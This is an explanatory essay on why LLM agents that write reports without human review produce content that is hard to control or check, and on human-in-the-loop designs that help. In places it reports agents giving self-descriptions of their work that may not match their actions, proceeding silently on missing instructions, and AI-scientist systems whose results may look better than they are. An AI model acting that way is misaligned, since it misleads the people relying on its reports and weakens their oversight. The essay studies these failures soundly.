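# Why naive LLM agents produce content that cannot be controlled or checked, and which human-in-the-loop designs help

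## What control and verifiability mean for an agent that writes

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text. An LLM agent uses such a model to operate tools that search the web, open files and run code, and to choose each next step based on the results. People use agents to write research reports, slide decks, briefings and data analyses, often from a one-sentence request.

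Researchers have no agreed definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic's definition is more useful for written content because it specifies who picks the steps. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's engineering guide, contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps in code beforehand. A workflow for briefings goes through the same stages every time, whereas an agent may search twice or forty times and may drop a question that turns out to be hard. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended tasks where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns that their errors can compound.

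### From request to finished text

*Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that write reports from web sources, divides the work into four stages. First, the agent plans by breaking the request into sub-goals. Second, it turns each sub-goal into search queries. Third, it explores the web and filters what it finds. Fourth, it selects evidence, arranges it and writes the report. The agent then formats the report and often runs a self-check, in which a model reads the draft and sends parts back for repair.

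Each stage depends on the ones before it. In the survey, the agent derives a list of sub-goals, the plan *P* = [*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ], from the original question and its own context. The queries for sub-goal *s*ᵢ depend on *P*, *s*ᵢ and the evidence so far. A topic left out of *P* therefore gets no queries and no evidence, and nothing in the report shows the omission. Zhang and colleagues add that LLM plans are brittle when the request is vague, and that an invented step can carry errors into every later stage.

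Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that an agent's self-critique does not guarantee that anyone has independently checked a claim. A second pass may catch a broken table or a contradiction, but it cannot recover what the user wanted but did not say.

An intermediate decision is a choice made between the request and the output, such as scope, sources, structure, metric or wording. A naive agent is an LLM agent that turns a request into finished content without showing a person any plan or choice to review.

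### A briefing on a city's buses

Suppose an official in an English city asks an agent to "write a two-page briefing on how well our buses are running." The request doesn't specify a time period, a data source or a measure of performance.

The measure alone can change the story. The Department for Transport's *Bus Punctuality Questionnaire*, which the UK ministry sends to local authorities, contains two. For services with fewer than six buses an hour, authorities report the share that leave on time, meaning between 1 minute early and 5 minutes 59 seconds late. For more frequent services they report excess waiting time, the extra minutes that passengers wait compared with a perfectly punctual service. The average wait comes from the gaps *h* between buses:

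average wait = Σ*h*² / (2 × Σ*h*)

Squaring gives long gaps extra weight, which makes sense because more people arrive during a long gap. In the ministry's worked example, six buses are due every ten minutes from 8:00 to 8:50, but they leave at 8:02, 8:11, 8:19, 8:30, 8:50 and 9:00. The timetable implies an average wait of 5 minutes. The observed gaps of 9, 8, 11, 20 and 10 minutes give 766/116, or 6.60 minutes, so the excess waiting time is 1.60 minutes. Under the on-time rule, four of the six buses were punctual. Both calculations are correct, but the official measure for a service this frequent is the wait, and an agent that uses the more familiar percentage will write that a third of the buses ran late.

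The measure also depends on other choices. *Bus Punctuality Statistics GB* reports that in 2007, 84% of buses were on time at the start of their route, but only 62% at stops more than an hour along it. The ministry's formula gives equal weight to route starts and intermediate stops. A bus that never ran counts as late, and priority goes to data from weekday peak hours in term time, so the measure is of little use for judging Sunday evening service.

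The source also matters. According to the Department for Transport's *Annual bus statistics, quality report*, only 60% of authorities answered the latest punctuality survey. Some used roadside observers and others used electronic vehicle locations, which may affect comparisons between places. The period can also mislead, because the department ran no survey for the year ending March 2020.

If the city is among those that did not answer, the agent discovers this halfway through and has to improvise. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that many of the assumptions made by web-browsing agents arise at points nobody could have predicted when agreeing the plan. In this case, the agent might download the location data that bus operators publish and calculate a percentage itself. The finished briefing would show only some of its decisions.

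| Decision | What the agent did | What a reader of the briefing can see |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Took the past three months | The dates |
| Source | Used operators' location data | A citation, but not the sources it passed over |
| Measure | Reported the share of buses on time | The name of the measure, with no hint of another |
| Point on the route | Measured at the first stop only | Nothing, unless the agent adds a note |
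| Cancelled buses | Left them out of the count | Nothing |
| Scope | Skipped evenings, Sundays and fares | Nothing; the reader has to think of the gap |
| Wording | Called the service "fairly reliable" | The phrase, without the threshold behind it |

People who work with agents complain about choices that agents make without telling them. One researcher in *Atlas* (2026), a study of scientists who use long-running agents, described these "silent choices" as points where the agent could have gone five ways and picked one as a matter of taste. Showing the steps does not fully solve this problem. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), the agent explained each step, yet four participants noted that they could see computed values but not the logic behind them.

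### Control and verifiability

Control is a person's ability to see, change and predictably affect an agent's intermediate decisions. A user who reads a log afterwards sees the decisions but can no longer change them. Someone who types "be more critical" into a chat box can change something, but has little idea whether the agent will alter the adjectives, the figures or the time period.

An output is verifiable if a person or a program can establish, with reasonable effort, that it is right. A correct output can still be unverifiable. Formal mathematics is the easy case because, as Ding and colleagues note, a proof assistant such as Lean can check an agent's proof mechanically. No such program exists for a briefing about buses, so a checker needs records of how it was produced. A trace records the sequence of an agent's actions, tool calls, code and intermediate results. Provenance is a narrower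 record that links one claim or number to the source or computation behind it.

Developers do not always release the records needed to reproduce a run. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with execution traces or random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's chance choices). The sample is small and centers on computational research, but the survey's two coders agreed more on these counts than on its more interpretive judgments.

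Control and verifiability can fail independently. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) imagine a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher reviews the agent's actions, confirms that the price matches the website and tells the agent to buy. At the door, the teacher faces a surcharge because the agent had assumed that every child lived in the state. The teacher could easily verify the quoted price but had no control over the residency assumption, because the agent never presented it as something to change. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call such an output "task-valid" (correct under the request as written) but not "user-valid". Designers cannot count on users to notice such assumptions themselves, since the 48 participants in the experiment rarely thought of alternative choices on their own.

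The official can also control the bus briefing but be unable to check it easily. Suppose the official approves the outline, chooses excess waiting time as the measure, and sets the period and the hours. The agent follows every instruction and returns a figure of 1.9 minutes, calculated from millions of location records with code that it then discarded. The figure may be right, but someone would have to redo the whole calculation to find out.

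The theory of human oversight draws a similar distinction. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively only with causal power over it, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do), self-control, and fitting intentions. Control is mostly causal power, plus enough knowledge to find the decisions, while verifiability is one part of epistemic access. The other two conditions concern the person, and software can influence them only indirectly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends the scheme with ideas from work design, reasoning that a motivating job may encourage the right intentions.

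### Approving, editing and watching

A human-in-the-loop design lets a person approve, edit or redirect the work before the agent finishes it. The person's job can differ greatly from one design to another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five user roles, from operator to observer. It illustrates all five with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and keeps the model and its tools constant.

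An approver accepts or rejects a choice that the agent has already framed. In Feng and colleagues' scenario, the agent proposes a casual document in bullet points and waits for consent before compiling it. This pause is a checkpoint, a fixed point at which an agent stops for human approval or correction. Approving takes so little effort that a disengaged user may click yes to anything. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes that more likely.

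Editing gives a person more control. The collaborator in the same essay deletes, rewrites and adds steps in the agent's plan, including steps that the agent would not have offered. The official with the bus briefing could strike out "share on time" and write in "evening services". For this to work, the plan has to be a specification, meaning a structured, human-readable plan that later stages of generation must follow. If the agent can revise the plan after displaying it, editing gives the person very little control.

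An observer follows the agent's run and can interrupt it. Feng and colleagues' observer has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. Sterz and colleagues hold that a mere observer cannot oversee effectively. A working switch gives the observer some causal power, but only to prevent a bad briefing, not to produce a better one. Someone who can interrupt the agent and then give it new instructions has considerably more control. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to monitor it, interpret and override its output, halt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and stay aware of automation bias. These requirements apply only to high-risk systems.

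Commercial products mix the roles too. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can edit the research plan before the run, follow its progress, and interrupt to change the focus or the sources. The report comes with citations and an activity history. MacRumors (2026) reported the arrival of the editable plan in February 2026. So "naive" describes how an agent is set up, and the same model may be naive in one product but not in another. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, based on 695 documented incidents. They found that what a person could know, see, stop and undo depended critically on how much the agent did between points of human involvement, not only on the model.

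### Where the claim comes from

The present wording of the claim comes from *Demonstrating ViviDoc* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, March 2026), a paper on interactive teaching documents with sliders and moving diagrams. They write in the abstract that LLM agents can automate the creation of these documents, but "naively applying them yields uncontrollable and unverifiable outputs".

Tang and colleagues give an argument for "uncontrollable" but no separate one for "unverifiable". They argue that the agent fills the gap between a teacher's intent and the code according to its own implicit preferences, and that teachers have no meaningful way to review or adjust the decisions in between. They also complain that datasets are scarce. *ViviDoc* (Tang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on the same system from the same month, describes outputs in its abstract only as "difficult to control".

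What counts as a naive agent also varies between studies. In the shorter paper's quality test, the "Naive Agent" is one prompt that asks a model for a complete web page in a single call. It has no tools and no loop, so it would not count as an agent under Anthropic's definition. Other studies use much more capable baselines, so a result against one naive agent may not apply to another.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

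Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring, measure how often an agent working alone gets things wrong, but not whether a reader would have caught the errors. Comparing an agent that has a written plan with one that does not can show that planning improves the output. This comparison is not evidence about human control if the researchers turn off human review to keep it fair, as Tang and colleagues did in the shorter ViviDoc paper.

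Many tests of human help involve no live person. Some use a scripted intervention, which is guidance that researchers write in advance and insert into a run in place of a person's response. A good result in these tests shows that the right information at the right moment helps, but not that a user would have that information or notice when it was needed. In other tests, a second LLM plays the user. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which favors more human involvement, warns that these simulated users often fail to reflect the variability of real human input.

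Experiments with live participants come closest to answering the question, but they can be tiny (the user study in the shorter ViviDoc paper had three people), and participants can feel in control without being in control.

Incident reports and audits of published documents show that failures happen outside the laboratory, but incident reports are a poor guide to how often they happen. Wang and colleagues drew their cases from two public databases of AI systems that had caused harm or controversy. When they sampled 280 records their search had not selected, they found that 23 also qualified. None of the 23 needed a new category, so their list of failure types is probably more complete than their count of cases.

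Interviews can supply reasons that a count leaves out. Every participant in *Atlas* said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. These are self-reports, and what they actually delegated might differ.

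## Arguments for why unattended generation escapes control and checking

Tang and colleagues argued for only half of their claim about naive agents, and a fuller case needs four arguments. The first two, about control, are that a short request leaves most decisions to the agent and that mistakes accumulate over a long run. The other two, about verifiability, are that checking a text takes far more effort than generating it and that an agent's description of its work is poor evidence of what it did.

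### Underspecification

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent responses remain possible. The premises of the argument from underspecification are that a request settles only a few of the decisions a document needs, that the agent makes the rest without asking, and that its defaults may not suit the user.

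Each open choice multiplies the number of documents that fit a request. Ten open choices with two acceptable options each allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different documents. The request for a bus briefing left at least seven choices open, which allows at least 128 versions even with only two options each.

Users could say more, but Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, explain why they often don't know what to say. The "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between what a person first intends and a prompt that anticipates what the model needs. It has three parts:

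- **Capability gap:** the user cannot spell out how to do the task. Someone who wants a two-page text cut to one page may be unable to list which points to keep.
- **Instruction gap:** the user knows what they want but cannot find words that the model will interpret correctly.
- **Intentionality gap:** the user has no clear idea of what the result should be about. People usually work this out while planning a text, but someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" skips the planning and then has to judge the toast anyway.

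This theory comes from cognitive science, and later experiments support parts of it. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. They examined 203 cases where a researcher had reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final question added information that was missing from the first. The first version often left out the scope (45%), the precise terminology (37%) or the user's preferences (33%). These shares are rough because the study had only three users.

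Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions, gave the edited questions to three agents, and scored the answers against the complete questions. The answers met fewer of the original needs, especially when the questions lacked scope or technical terms. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so checking every citation would not have revealed the unmet needs.

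The agents mostly failed to detect missing information. Their searches relied less on the user's words and more on terms found in neither the question nor the retrieved documents, which suggests that the agents filled the gaps from their training.

Other studies support the premise that agents proceed without asking. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through and let the model either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol took an ordinary action in 81.3%, 36.7% and 94.6% of its responses in three simulated environments, though it could still see its earlier actions, which gave it some clues about the goal. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five instructions with ambiguous verbs such as "finalize", and none of the models pointed out the ambiguity to the user.

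An agent can also proceed and state its assumptions. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents' behavior, separates flagged assumptions from unflagged ones. Flagging helps a reader find an assumption but doesn't make it correct. In three of four conditions in Wen and colleagues' experiment, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents unaware of any gaps, perhaps because agents noticed only the worst ones.

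The third premise is the weakest. The figure of 1,024 is based on treating every choice as equally open and important, but users don't care about many of them, and agents don't choose at random. Yang and colleagues tested 60 plausible requirements for tasks such as travel advice. In 41.1% of cases where a prompt left a requirement out, the models still met it at least 98% of the time. That share was higher for formatting requirements (70.7%) and lower for requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveler about the weather.

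These guesses were fragile, and after a model update, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because performance fell by up to 19% as the prompts grew longer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long prompts better. The argument is therefore weak for headings and tone, but fairly strong for requirements that only this user has.

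### Compounding errors

A small error rate per step can do serious damage over a long job. If each step an agent takes keeps 99% of the content intact, the intact share after *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 82% after twenty steps, 61% after fifty and about half after 69.

The calculation assumes that each step independently damages a random 1% of whatever is still intact, and that no later step repairs anything. If every step garbles the same difficult table, 99% of the document survives all twenty steps. But if the agent picks the wrong time period in step two, every later figure may be wrong, and the damage spreads faster than the formula predicts.

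Repair changes the result considerably. Let *x* be the intact share and suppose each step also fixes a tenth of the existing damage:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 0.99*x*ₙ + 0.10(1 − *x*ₙ)

The share of content that is intact is 92% after twenty steps and levels off near 91% no matter how long the agent runs. Whether errors compound therefore depends on how well the agent finds its own mistakes.

Average success rates don't show how an agent's failures are distributed across tasks. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents with the same average, one that succeeds once in three tries on every task and another that succeeds every time on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. The 99% figure is also only an illustration, but DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of long document-editing jobs, measures such losses directly.

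When the agent runs unattended, nobody can interrupt the decay. If someone restored all the lost content after every five steps, the intact share would never fall below 95%. Someone who sees only the finished document has to find the damage from twenty steps at once, without knowing where it began.

### The cost of checking

An agent can produce a fluent page in seconds. To check one claim on that page, a person has to find the source, read the relevant part and decide whether it supports the claim. If a report contains 80 factual claims and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes four hours. Few people who delegated the report to save time will do this, and automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, makes them even less likely to.

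Readers can check a sample, but a sample misses things. If four of the 80 claims are wrong and the reader checks 20 at random, the chance of missing all four is

(60 × 59 × 58 × 57) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ≈ 31%

Even a complete check would not reveal the kind of mismatch that Wen and colleagues found.

Specialists face the same imbalance. Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on October 6, 2026, and that its models had worked on each for an average of three hours. Experts can need far longer to read one. OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had come with machine-checkable code.

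The effort needed to check content varies, however. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) describes software that shows the source of each extracted data point and jumps to the relevant passage. Anecdotally, researchers could check every data point and still spend less time than if they had extracted the data on their own. So the argument applies mainly to documents without good provenance.

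### Self-report

A user who can't check the report might ask the agent what it did. The agent might answer, "I compared every figure with the ministry's data," but it generates this sentence the same way it generates the report, and it can do so whether or not it opened the data. A trace is better evidence because the software that runs the tools records each action as it happens.

Checking only the finished product can miss a violation, as one of the 48 tasks in *AM-Bench* shows. The agent has to set access permissions on a directory, and it fails if it opens a prohibited credential file along the way, even if the final permissions are correct. The evaluators find the violation in the action log. Wen and colleagues also used logs to trace where the agents' search terms came from, and they excluded closed systems that don't reveal their searches.

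This argument shows that an agent's account is insufficient, not that it is usually false. An accurate summary can be more useful than thousands of log entries because a reader can use it to decide where to look. Logs of actions also have gaps. In the "xxxx" experiment, the model sometimes acknowledged that the task was missing and went ahead anyway, and sometimes went ahead without comment. A log of its actions alone would not show this difference. Similarly, a trace can confirm that the agent opened the ministry's data, but its reason for preferring another source may appear only in text it generated.

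### The case for leaving agents alone

Stronger models may infer more of what users want. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of the unstated requirements, about a fifth more than the smaller Llama 3.3. If that trend continues, the argument from underspecification will weaken.

Better research skills do not guarantee better guesses about missing details, though. Two compact models trained for research outperformed GPT-5.4 on Wen and colleagues' complete questions but lost more quality when details were missing, perhaps partly because they started from higher scores. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) found that agents building websites grasped the general intent well but treated incomplete instructions as complete. Some information also cannot be inferred from the request. An agent given only the official's one-sentence request could not learn that a councillor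 had complained about Sunday buses, but it might if it had access to the official's email.

Constraints are a particular problem because work can look finished without meeting them. Huang and colleagues conducted 20,160 runs with five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools). When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance fell by 73 points. The evaluators applied constraints that the agents had not always received, so the drop in compliance reflects unmet requirements more than disobedience.

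Automatic checking is a stronger counterargument. Yang and colleagues used LLMs to check whether outputs met most of their requirements, and the verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time, but someone had to write the requirements first. Formal mathematics is a stronger example because the checker doesn't rely on a model's judgment. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people needed about 20 work-years to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code.

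### What the Riemann hypothesis proof shows

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though no person could read that much code in a day.

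They tested four things:

1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared the theorem with the statement in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

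Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these checkers went through the full proof in under 28 minutes. This answers the argument that checking takes too long. Errors also can't compound in a checked proof, because Lean rejects any invalid step, and no one had to trust Claude's description of its work.

The first test still needed people. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported on a project that had written the formal statement before the proof existed. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily such a statement can go wrong. In its two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³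 + 0³ = 0³.

Lean would reject any attempted proof of that version. A true statement that isn't the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked its main theorem.

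The Riemann hypothesis is also a convenient case because Mathlib already contained the necessary definitions. The statement of another AI-formalized result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepted it is still an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof. Few readers of any document meet that standard, but his objection separates verification from understanding. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the proof by machine on November 21, but his 265-page explanation, dated a day later, still rested on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

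A program can recompute an excess waiting time in a bus briefing, but it can't check a claim that buses are "running well", because no library defines that phrase the way Mathlib defines mathematical terms. The official would have to supply the definition, and a naive agent never prompts them for it.

### How much to involve people

Even useful interruptions cost time. Zou and colleagues, who argue that human-agent systems should come before full autonomy, express the trade-off as a formula:

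*U* = *V* · *S* − *C*ₕ − *C*ₑ

Here *U* is the usefulness of the system, *V* the value of a successful task, *S* the success rate, *C*ₕ the cost of human involvement and *C*ₑ the cost of errors. The best level of involvement maximises *U*. Suppose a correct briefing is worth £200 and a review costs £30 of the official's time. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Setup | *V* · *S* | *C*ₕ | *C*ₑ | *U* |
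|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent alone (70% success) | £140 | £0 | £60 | £80 |
| Weaker agent with review (90%) | £180 | £30 | £20 | £130 |
| Stronger agent alone (95%) | £190 | £0 | £10 | £180 |
| Stronger agent with review (97%) | £194 | £30 | £6 | £158 |

Review is worthwhile only for the weaker agent. Zou and colleagues accept this and expect the best level of human involvement to fall as models improve. In response to the complaint about delays, they suggest that agents do most subtasks alone and ask for help only at critical decisions. They concede that human feedback can be noisy or wrong, but argue that without it an agent may repeat its own biases.

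Their position is therefore partly a claim about the models of 2025, and it weakens as those models become outdated. The formula is also hard to use, because the official has to know the success rate and how much harm errors do, and can't know either one if nobody can check the briefings.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, call a system "human-in-the-loop" only if the AI makes the decision and people guide or correct it. If a person decides and the AI assists, they call it "AI-in-the-loop". They start from the task rather than the model, recommending automation for well-defined tasks and collaboration where the context is hard to define. In education, for example, they would automate grading assignments but have teachers decide how to update the curriculum.

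A well-defined task is often part of one that is not well defined. For example, checking whether two drugs interact is a well-defined part of medical diagnosis, which is not itself well defined. Similarly, an agent could calculate the excess waiting time on its own, while the official decides whether the briefing should measure waiting time.

Zou and colleagues expect better models to reduce the need for people, whereas Natarajan and colleagues argue that a better model does not by itself make a vague task well defined, so some decisions should stay with people even if the agent rarely makes mistakes. The Riemann hypothesis example fits the second view well, since the AI could do so much alone because people had already stated the goal exactly. Both papers are position papers, and neither tests its recommendation.

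If people are to step in only sometimes, the system has to let them. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervenability" to describe systems whose interface lets a person temporarily change an automated process before the system resumes. The interface should show selected parts of the process, suggest possible interventions, and make them easy to start, finish and sometimes undo.

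Herrmann's main example is a self-parking car. A driver who sees small children approaching can pause the car until they have passed. A driver who wants to protect a tree can take over the steering, or make the car turn back earlier than usual this once. An emergency stop allows none of this because it ends the process. Herrmann adds that intervention should be an exception, and that if users have to step in routinely, the organization should reconfigure or replace the system.

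This would let the official pause a writing agent, switch the measure from punctuality to waiting time for this briefing only, and resume the run. But unlike the driver, who can see the children and the tree, the official cannot see that the agent has left out Sunday services. An intervention interface for written content has to show the agent's choices, including what it left out, before the official can use any of the controls.

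## Controlled tests of agents working alone

An interface that lets people intervene in an agent's work is worth building only if agents go wrong often enough on their own. Researchers study this with controlled tests, in which agents work without correction on tasks whose right results are known in advance.

### Twenty edits in a row

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits by a model. Comparing each edited version with a correct one would require someone to write thousands of correct versions, so the Microsoft researchers used pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first.

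One of their documents is the accounting ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club. The model first receives an instruction to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it receives an instruction to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference is damage. Laban and colleagues call this pair of edits a round trip. They chained ten round trips together, which makes 20 interactions, and scored the document after each round trip:

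score after *k* interactions = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ)

Here *s* is the original document, *ŝ*ₖ is the version after *k* interactions, and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 100%. Each type of document has its own program for calculating sim. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients (40% of the score), the steps (40%) and the tips (20%). Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but writing 800 g does.

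The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 of these test environments from 52 fields of work, including crystallography, genealogy and music notation. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), five to ten pairs of edits, and related files that the model doesn't need. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. In the main test, nobody reviewed the models' work between edits. The models also had no tools, so they were not agents in Anthropic's sense.

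The last column of the table shows what the score would be if every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Predicted after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
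| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 |

On average, the top three models lost about 25%, and all 19 models lost about half. Compounding the loss from the first round trip overestimates the damage. Opus kept 94.2% in its first round trip, which would leave about 55% after ten at the same rate, but it actually kept 73.1%. In its last round trip, it lost only 1.6% of what remained.

Differences between documents can explain some of the slowdown. Suppose half the documents lose 10% of their remaining content in every round trip and the other half lose nothing. On average, 95% remains after one round trip. A steady 5% loss would leave 60% after ten, but the average in this example is 67%, because the documents that lose content have less left to lose each time. Repetition probably contributes too, because most environments have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some are used twice, and repeating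 an edit can't do much more damage to a table it has already garbled. The model is unlikely to be repairing earlier damage, because each session starts from the current version and the model never sees the original again.

When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7 and GPT 4.1 to 33.3. The loss slowed but showed no sign of leveling off.

Individual runs lost points mostly in sudden drops, although the averages look like a steady decline. Most round trips did little or no damage, but a few lowered the score by 10 points or more. These large drops account for 81% to 86% of the total loss for the top three models. After 20 interactions, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had had at least one. Checking the first few edits closely and finding nothing wrong therefore gives a user little assurance about later ones. Early scores are also a poor guide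 to how models will compare later, as GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions and 16 points apart after 20.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly kept it but introduced errors. A reader may notice a missing section, but an altered figure in a ledger that looks complete is much harder to spot.

### Where the damage was smaller

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain for which most models were ready, and 17 of the 19 preserved it almost perfectly. Models generally did better on code and other highly structured documents than on prose. Laban and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that models perform best where a program can check their output, which makes it possible to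 reward correct work during training. If this explains the difference, models may do the most damage to the documents that are hardest to check.

GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, with a final score of 91.4 at 1,000 tokens and 59.9 at 10,000. An extra 1,000 tokens lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. A two-page bus briefing is near the short end of this range, while a full research report is often longer than 10,000 tokens. Removing irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

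Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a basic harness for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse than without it. Scores fell by about 6 points on average, though GPT 5.4 lost only 3. The tools let a model search and replace text instead of regenerating the whole file, but the models often rewrote the files by hand anyway. They also had to process two to five times as much text. GPT 5.4 used code far more often than GPT 4.1 did, so newer models may benefit more from tools. The result doesn't apply to commercial agents that developers have tuned for a particular job.

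A second model could not reliably find the damage either. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to compare original and reconstructed documents, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the scores from the specialized programs (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation fell to 0.47 in the harder cases, where the two documents were about the same length. Model judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Many naive agents finish by checking their own work in this way, usually without an intact original to compare against.

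### How far the editing results reach

The method can give a high score to a model that makes a poor first edit, as long as the edit is easy to reverse. According to an LLM judge, the models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, so the scores may be slightly too high.

The instructions were also unusually precise, because every edit had to be exactly reversible, and an edit like "improve the writing style" is not. DELEGATE-52 therefore provides little evidence about the effects of vague instructions. The model damages parts of the document that the user never asked it to change, even though the user has stated exactly what they want.

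Microsoft Research's follow-up post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 15, 2026), describes the benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool that doesn't measure whether a task succeeded or a user was satisfied. The post also says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools. This is plausible, but the post gives no scores for any such system.

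Newer models have replaced all the leading ones in the table, but they seem to have no published DELEGATE-52 scores. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so today's best models probably lose much less than 25%. The pattern of rare, large errors may persist in newer models, since it appeared in both weak and strong ones. Laban and colleagues found that stronger models were no better at avoiding small errors, but made fewer large ones and made them later.

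### Two AI scientists and an invented task

In DELEGATE-52, the user specifies every edit. AI scientist systems make far more decisions themselves, because they turn a research question into experiments and then a finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, running both without human involvement.

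Luo and colleagues invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each item is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method that predicts the labels and write a paper about it. The researchers then checked for four faults that would make the results look better than they were.

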